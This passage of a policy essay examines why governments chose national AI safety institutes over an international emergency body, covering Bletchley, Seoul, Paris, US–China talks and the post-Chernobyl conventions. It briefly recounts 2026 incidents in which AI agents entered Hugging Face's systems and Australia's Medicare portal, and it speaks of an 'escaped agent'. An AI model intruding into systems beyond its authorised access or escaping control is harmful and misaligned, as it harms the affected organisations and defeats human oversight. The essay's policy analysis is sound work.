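| US–China channel | Two governments | No public duty to report | Further exchange by November 2026 | None announced |
| British G20 plan | Britain, which hopes to persuade the others | None yet | Presidency in 2027 | None |

The Venice signatories gave no deadlines either, but they were writing a proposal and could leave the details to negotiators. The governments negotiating in Paris could have adopted the 72-hour deadline in New York's law or the 15-day deadline in California's, and named an office in each country to take the call.

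None of the arrangements is an emergency agreement of the kind described in the Venice proposals. The Paris signatories accepted some duties but left out most of what officials would need in an emergency. The American and Chinese governments created a channel for emergencies but did not publish what either must send through it. Neither arrangement includes a tripwire or a joint contingency plan.

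The case for the declaration is reasonable, but it would be stronger if the signatories had scheduled their next meeting or given someone the job of building the alert system. Companies and governments agreed on the declaration quickly, it is open to new signatories, and any reporting system needs common categories of incident. A treaty with penalties would have taken far longer and might have attracted fewer signatures.

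Had the declaration been in force in August, it would have changed little in the case of the Medicare breach. OpenAI would have been bound by a promise to share serious incidents in a "timely" way, but Australia would not have been a party, and OpenAI would still have had to decide when to write and where to send the email.

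## Why governments chose national institutes

By late 2026 governments had a network of institutes, a declaration from Paris and a channel between Washington and Beijing, but no international emergency body. Britain and the United States announced their institutes ten months before the scientists met in Venice, so they cannot have compared the institutes with the Venice proposal before choosing them. They did have a chance to consider an international body in 2023, when Downing Street raised the idea.

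### The watchdog that Britain had in mind

In June 2023 The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, relayed a British press report that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna organisation that monitors the use of nuclear energy. According to the Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden*, Sunak planned to propose such a watchdog to President Biden that week, along with an AI summit and an international research body linked to CERN, the European physics laboratory.

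Biden said afterwards that the United States looked to Britain to "lead the effort" on regulating AI, as LBC's *US looking to UK to lead the effort on AI regulation talks* (2023) reported. The remark was friendly but did not commit him to any particular organisation.

By October Sunak's advisers were visiting China, the EU and the United States to agree on a statement about AI risks. They were also promoting Britain's AI taskforce for a global role, according to Computing's *Government trying to formalise AI risks before November summit*. On 26 October Sunak announced that Britain would establish an AI safety institute, and the taskforce became that institute a week later. A British institute with global ambitions had replaced the planned global watchdog in London, and neither Sunak's speech nor the institute's founding paper explains why. Perhaps other governments showed little interest,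 but that is a guess.

Britain and South Korea both considered an international body. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, called for an AI organisation under the United Nations, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*. Six months later, leaders at the Seoul summit agreed to link national institutes instead.

The published accounts of the Venice meeting and the network's own texts do not record any government's answer to the scientists, though officials may have answered privately. The nearest thing to a public refusal is the Trump administration's rejection of global AI governance, but that came a year later and covered far more than the Venice proposal. It is therefore safer to say that governments did not take up the proposed body than that they refused it. The question remains why two governments raised the idea of an international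 organisation in 2023 and ended up with national ones.

### Reasons the founders gave

#### Secrets and access

In Britain, the main public argument for a national institute was security. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) objected that the companies developing AI were the only ones testing its safety, and said that "only nation states have the power and legitimacy to keep their people safe."

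The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives a more practical reason. Some tests require "very sensitive knowledge", so only governments can run them. For example, to judge whether a chatbot gives useful advice on making a nerve agent, testers have to know what useful advice would look like. Governments with this knowledge will not want to share it with the staff of an international organisation.

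AI companies also have confidential information to protect. Sunak said they had already trusted Britain with "privileged access to their models", and he presented this as the reason Britain was well placed to create the institute. Matt Clifford, who helped design the taskforce, told TIME that governments had protocols for communicating with each other but until recently had none for communicating with OpenAI and Anthropic. A national institute was partly a way to establish communication with these companies.

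A company that shows an unreleased model to one government knows who will see it. If it gave the model to a body with dozens of member states, it would have to trust all of them, including some that are home to its competitors. The White House's 2026 request to keep new models from British testers suggests that this concern can arise even between close allies.

However, this argument concerns models and dangerous knowledge, and an incident report need not contain either. The British founding paper lists several ways the institute might help information flow, including a clear process for the public to report harms from AI systems, a process for companies to disclose information to bodies responsible for public safety, and information sharing between governments "to enable a global response to AI developments". The government noted that cybersecurity, nuclear power and food safety already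 had similar processes.

The British government had therefore thought of something like the Venice reporting system ten months before Venice. It listed these measures only as possibilities and said the institute would share information voluntarily, but it evidently did not believe secrecy ruled the measures out.

#### A young science

Sunak also asked how anyone could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". He applied the same reasoning to diplomacy, arguing that countries could not hope to work together on the risks without a shared understanding of them. At Bletchley, participants in a session on safety testing agreed to work towards shared methods and, "in due course", shared standards, according to the chair's statement (UK government, 2023).

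Experts disagreed about basic terms. Writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, after the Seoul summit, Courtney Lang pointed out that they had not agreed on how "frontier", "advanced" and "general purpose" models differ, or on what counts as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. If states had signed a treaty in 2024 requiring them to register frontier models, each could have registered a different set and claimed to comply. Lang therefore had good reason to recommend that the institutes start with common measurements.

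Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Sunak exaggerated how little was known about AI. In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), he called Sunak's claim "overly bleak" and pointed to years of research on how AI works and on its social and ethical risks. The claim was better supported for the most extreme risks, such as loss of control, about which experts disagreed much more.

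Other governments drew a different conclusion from the same science. The EU was completing its AI Act, and Biden had just signed an executive order on AI safety. Sunak's first reason not to "rush to regulate" was "a point of principle", a presumption in favour of innovation. He gave the lack of understanding second, introducing it with "in any case", so he might well have avoided regulation even if the science had been better.

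#### Influence and industry

Sunak said openly that by leading on safety, Britain would attract more of the jobs and investment that AI would bring. According to the institute's founding paper, the institute would also make the country a global hub for safety research and deepen its stake in a "strategically important technology". When the UK government launched the institute, it said it wanted to cement Britain's position as a world leader in AI safety. Clifford, who represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, argued that this leadership was already bringing in talent and investment.

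The Americans were also open about competing with other countries. Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, told the Bletchley summit that countries had to solve global problems together but that "we will compete as nations". She announced the American institute at the summit, before the British one had officially opened. Meanwhile, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on American AI policy elsewhere to attract more press attention, according to Bloomberg News' *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

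Anand Menon, who directs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the Americans had "definitely cut across the summit". Officials on both sides denied any tension. A British official said that the American government had told Britain about its institute months earlier and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. This is plausible, but the American government could have coordinated with Britain and still not wanted a British institute to be the only one.

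National institutes allowed both Britain and the United States to claim leadership, whereas only one country could host a global watchdog. Britain would have gained at least as much influence from a watchdog in London as from a national institute, but the United States had little reason to accept a British host, since American AI companies had attracted more than ten times as much investment as British ones in the previous year.

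### Washington's objection to global control

The Trump administration has been much blunter than its predecessor. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the United Nations in September 2025 that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI (Axios, 2025). At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he again warned against "bureaucracies and centralized control" (AFP, 2026).

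The administration has commercial and political reasons. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) told ministers that America wanted to be "the global partner of choice" as AI spread. An international body that could bar products from members' markets would threaten that aim. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said that many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or had been influenced by Chinese companies.

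Another reason is disbelief in the danger. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power* links the administration's position to its scepticism about large-scale risks from AI. Kratsios had called existential risk an "ideological fixation". Officials who do not expect an emergency see no need for a body to handle one. This reason has probably lost some force since October 2026, when the administration created its AI task force and demanded immediate reports of incidents.

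The United States has remained open to some kinds of coordination. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026), he added that officials were discussing the benefits of working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes, though they had not reached a decision. Three months later the administration agreed to an AI incident channel with China.

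These statements suggest that Washington objects to bodies that could tell it what to do. Kratsios rejected exactly the kind of body the Venice signatories wanted, one that would audit national regulations and might eventually impose penalties. A procedure for the American institute to warn the Japanese one about an escaped agent would not give anyone control over American policy, and Helberg's remarks leave room for it.

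The Trump administration's objection helps to explain why governments have not built an international body since 2025, but it came too late to explain why the network started without one. Biden was president when Britain and the United States founded their institutes, and when the network's members adopted a mission statement that omitted incident reporting.

### Reasons analysts infer

#### An institute needs no treaty

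A prime minister can create a national institute by deciding to, whereas an international body with duties for its members requires governments to agree on who belongs, who pays and how to vote, and many would then need their parliaments' approval. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, delivered at Bletchley, Sunak (2023) attributed the two new institutes to "the decision that I have taken" along with Harris. He already had the taskforce, with a research team and £100 million, and the Americans placed their institute inside NIST, an existing agency.

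The evidence that governments chose national institutes because they were the easy option is indirect, since ministers rarely give that as a reason. Before the Bletchley summit, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) predicted that governments would not agree on an international regulatory framework there, and described rapid technical progress and competition as obstacles. A policymaker familiar with the international talks told CSIS that binding international rules were unlikely any time soon, and expected governments to begin with common principles among like-minded allies and gradually include others.

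A government can also easily change what its national institute does. In June 2025 the new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, directed the American institute to help industry develop voluntary standards. He did not need any other government's consent, which he might have needed if a treaty had set the institute's tasks.

#### China's place

Any international emergency body has to decide whether to admit China. If China joins, American companies and agencies will be reluctant to share anything sensitive. If it doesn't, the body will have no official counterpart to call when a Chinese system causes an incident. A network of partners can start work without making that decision.

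Sunak invited China to his summit and defended the decision, saying that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without trying to engage all the leading AI powers. China signed the general declaration on risks, but only a smaller group of "like-minded governments" and companies agreed to work together on testing models before release.

The network's founders may have left China out to avoid this problem, but this is an inference. American officials described the members as allies and like-minded partners, which is consistent with it, but they did not say why those members were chosen.

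Some evidence also suggests that governments will work with China when the task is modest enough. Every country at Bletchley, including China, agreed to nominate experts for an international report on the state of AI science. Bengio chaired the report, and the British institute housed his secretariat. The report was to summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations, so no government had to reveal secrets or accept obligations. China's presence seems to become an obstacle when governments want to do more than this.

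### Which reasons fit the network's behaviour

All six reasons are plausible, so it helps to check them against what the network's members did later. The members share test methods but have not published a procedure for sharing incident reports. In February 2026, NIST promised that its institute would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

| Reason | Who gave it | Would it lead to shared methods but no shared incident reports? | Would it lead to the American stress on national interests? |
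|---|---|---|---|
| An institute needs no treaty | Analysts | No: officials can exchange either without a treaty | No |
| Secrets stay with one government | British founders | Partly: reports can reveal weaknesses, but officials can remove the details | Partly |
| The science is too young | British founders | Partly: it explains the work on methods | No |
| States want influence and industry | British and American founders | Yes | Yes |
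| The US rejects global control | Trump administration | No: voluntary exchange would not threaten US control | Yes |
| A network avoids the question of China | Analysts | No: the members are all partners | Partly: NIST also wants to counter authoritarian influence |

The wish for influence best fits governments' willingness to share test methods and their reluctance to report incidents. A government that persuades others to use its test methods helps its own companies, which already know them. NIST noted that the consensus the network's members published reflected much of what the American institute was already doing. But a government that reports an incident at one of its own companies to a foreign regulator may drive away that company's customers.

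Explaining the choice by national interests is too easy, because almost anything a government does can be described as serving its interests. If a government had created a powerful emergency body in its own capital, the same explanation would have applied. It also fits some members better than others. Kenya and Australia have no leading AI company to protect and would benefit from receiving other countries' reports, so if interests alone decided the matter, we would expect them to have asked for a reporting procedure. They may have done so in private, and the countries with more to lose may have declined.

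The procedure may be missing simply because most of the institutes had few incident reports to share. The British government wrote in its institute's founding paper that the institute "is not a regulator", and companies have no duty to send it anything. Even in late 2026, the EU's AI Office was unusual among the members in receiving reports by law, and the other nine would have had little to offer it in return.

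One explanation is that governments were reluctant to regulate AI in 2023. They created institutes that depended on companies' goodwill, so companies did not have to report to them. When lawmakers later required reports, they usually told companies to send them to other bodies.

If the members have not exchanged reports only because they lacked them, they should begin once more national laws require developers to submit them, as a law Australia is planning for 2027 would. If they are protecting their industries, they will keep the reports to themselves even then. The lack of reports seems the better explanation for the network's first two years, when hardly any reporting law was in force. It is less convincing after the intrusions of 2026, when both the British and American governments had strong reason to ask their partners what they knew.

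Governments probably had more than one reason for choosing national institutes, since they acted at different times and under different leaders. Institutes came first because they were easy to create, and American opposition has made a body with real powers unlikely since 2025.

### What governments did after Chernobyl

Governments have created an international warning system quickly before. A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radioactivity. Five months after the explosion, on 26 September, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions at a special session in Vienna.

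The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident requires a state to warn other countries "forthwith" if an accident may send a significant amount of radioactive material across its borders. The state can warn them directly or through the IAEA, and it must give the time, place and nature of the accident. This convention came into force within about a month of its adoption. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency sets out how a country can ask for help and the terms on which others provide it.

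Several things made this speed possible. The accident had done obvious harm, and neighbouring countries could measure the fallout on their own soil, so they didn't need to be persuaded that the danger was real. The IAEA was 29 years old, had both superpowers as members, and could host the negotiations. The drafters could start from voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance that the agency's experts had written in the two years before the accident. Both sides in the Cold War also wanted an agreement. The leaders of the G7 called for a convention in early May, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, proposed an early warning system later that month.

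The conventions also set no safety standards for reactors and no penalties for a state that failed to warn its neighbours. Governments did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of nuclear power plants until 1994, eight years later. The IAEA is still encouraging member states to join both earlier conventions, according to its *Nuclear and Radiation Safety* (2025).

This history weakens three of the reasons for avoiding an international arrangement. Treaties can be quick, at least after a disaster. Rivals can agree to warn each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Negotiators can also agree on a tripwire without setting a precise threshold, so a poor understanding of AI need not rule one out. The nuclear negotiators required a state to give notice if a release could be of "radiological safety significance" for another country, and left that phrase undefined.

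But AI has no organisation like the IAEA that already has the main powers as members, so governments would have to create one or give the job to another body, such as the UN. The incidents of 2026 were also too small to create the same urgency; no one was hurt, for example, when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

AI incidents can also be harder to detect than nuclear accidents. Radioactive dust from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, but Australian officials did not notice the agent in the Medicare portal until OpenAI told them. The nuclear conventions place the duty to report on states, which usually know where their reactors are and hear when one fails. But a government may not know that a private company's agent has escaped unless the company says so. A convention on AI incidents would therefore be of little use until each member required companies by law to report them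 to the state.

A detailed report on how an AI agent broke into a network might also help someone repeat the attack before others have fixed the same flaw, whereas a country that learns of a reactor accident cannot use the news to cause another one. Governments could reduce this risk by sending a short warning first and the technical details later, under protection, but they would have to agree on that in advance.

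The comparison supports a narrow duty to warn more than it supports the larger body that the Venice signatories wanted. It also supports drafting texts before the emergency, as Chatham House has since proposed for AI. Government experts in 1986 finished their texts in about four weeks partly because the guidelines already existed.

### National bodies as parts of an international one

Defenders of the institutes can argue that governments have not chosen between national and international bodies. The Venice statement published by IDAIS makes domestic authorities the "initial step", and the international body would have no members without them.

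The British government described its own plan in similar terms. It wrote in the founding paper that the institute's evidence would lay the foundations for "technically grounded international governance". Sunak called a more international approach to safety "our ultimate goal". At Bletchley, Britain also promised to help other countries develop their ability to test AI. Soon after the summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) also saw it as laying the foundations for an international AI safety regime.

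The IAEA's work supports the reply, because much of it consists of helping countries regulate nuclear safety themselves. In the year to June 2025, the agency gave 13 states specific advice on their nuclear legislation and held a workshop for Caribbean countries on how to organise and staff an independent regulator. A country without a competent regulator gets less from an international safety agency, because nobody there can act on its advice.

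The reply is right that national institutes should come before a global body. Such a body would have had almost no national experts to consult in 2023, and a government that cannot get reports from its own AI developers cannot share that information with other governments.

The Venice proposals called for national authorities that could detect AI incidents and respond to them. The British government wrote in its institute's founding paper that the institute would have no responsibility for decisions on releasing a model and did not aim to declare any system safe. Such an institute can advise an emergency authority but cannot act as one, which makes it less convincing that governments meant the institutes as the first part of an international regime. If they had, one would also expect the institutes to gain powers over time, but the members instead narrowed the network's declared purpose to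 the science of measurement.

The offices that are closer to what the scientists had in mind, such as California's emergency office and the American task force, are mostly outside the network, though the EU's AI Office is the main exception. An international body could bring these offices together and use the institutes as technical advisers, but connecting them may be harder than linking the institutes was. A Californian official who receives a report, for example, has no seat in the network and does not conduct foreign policy, so a warning to another country would probably have to go through Washington.
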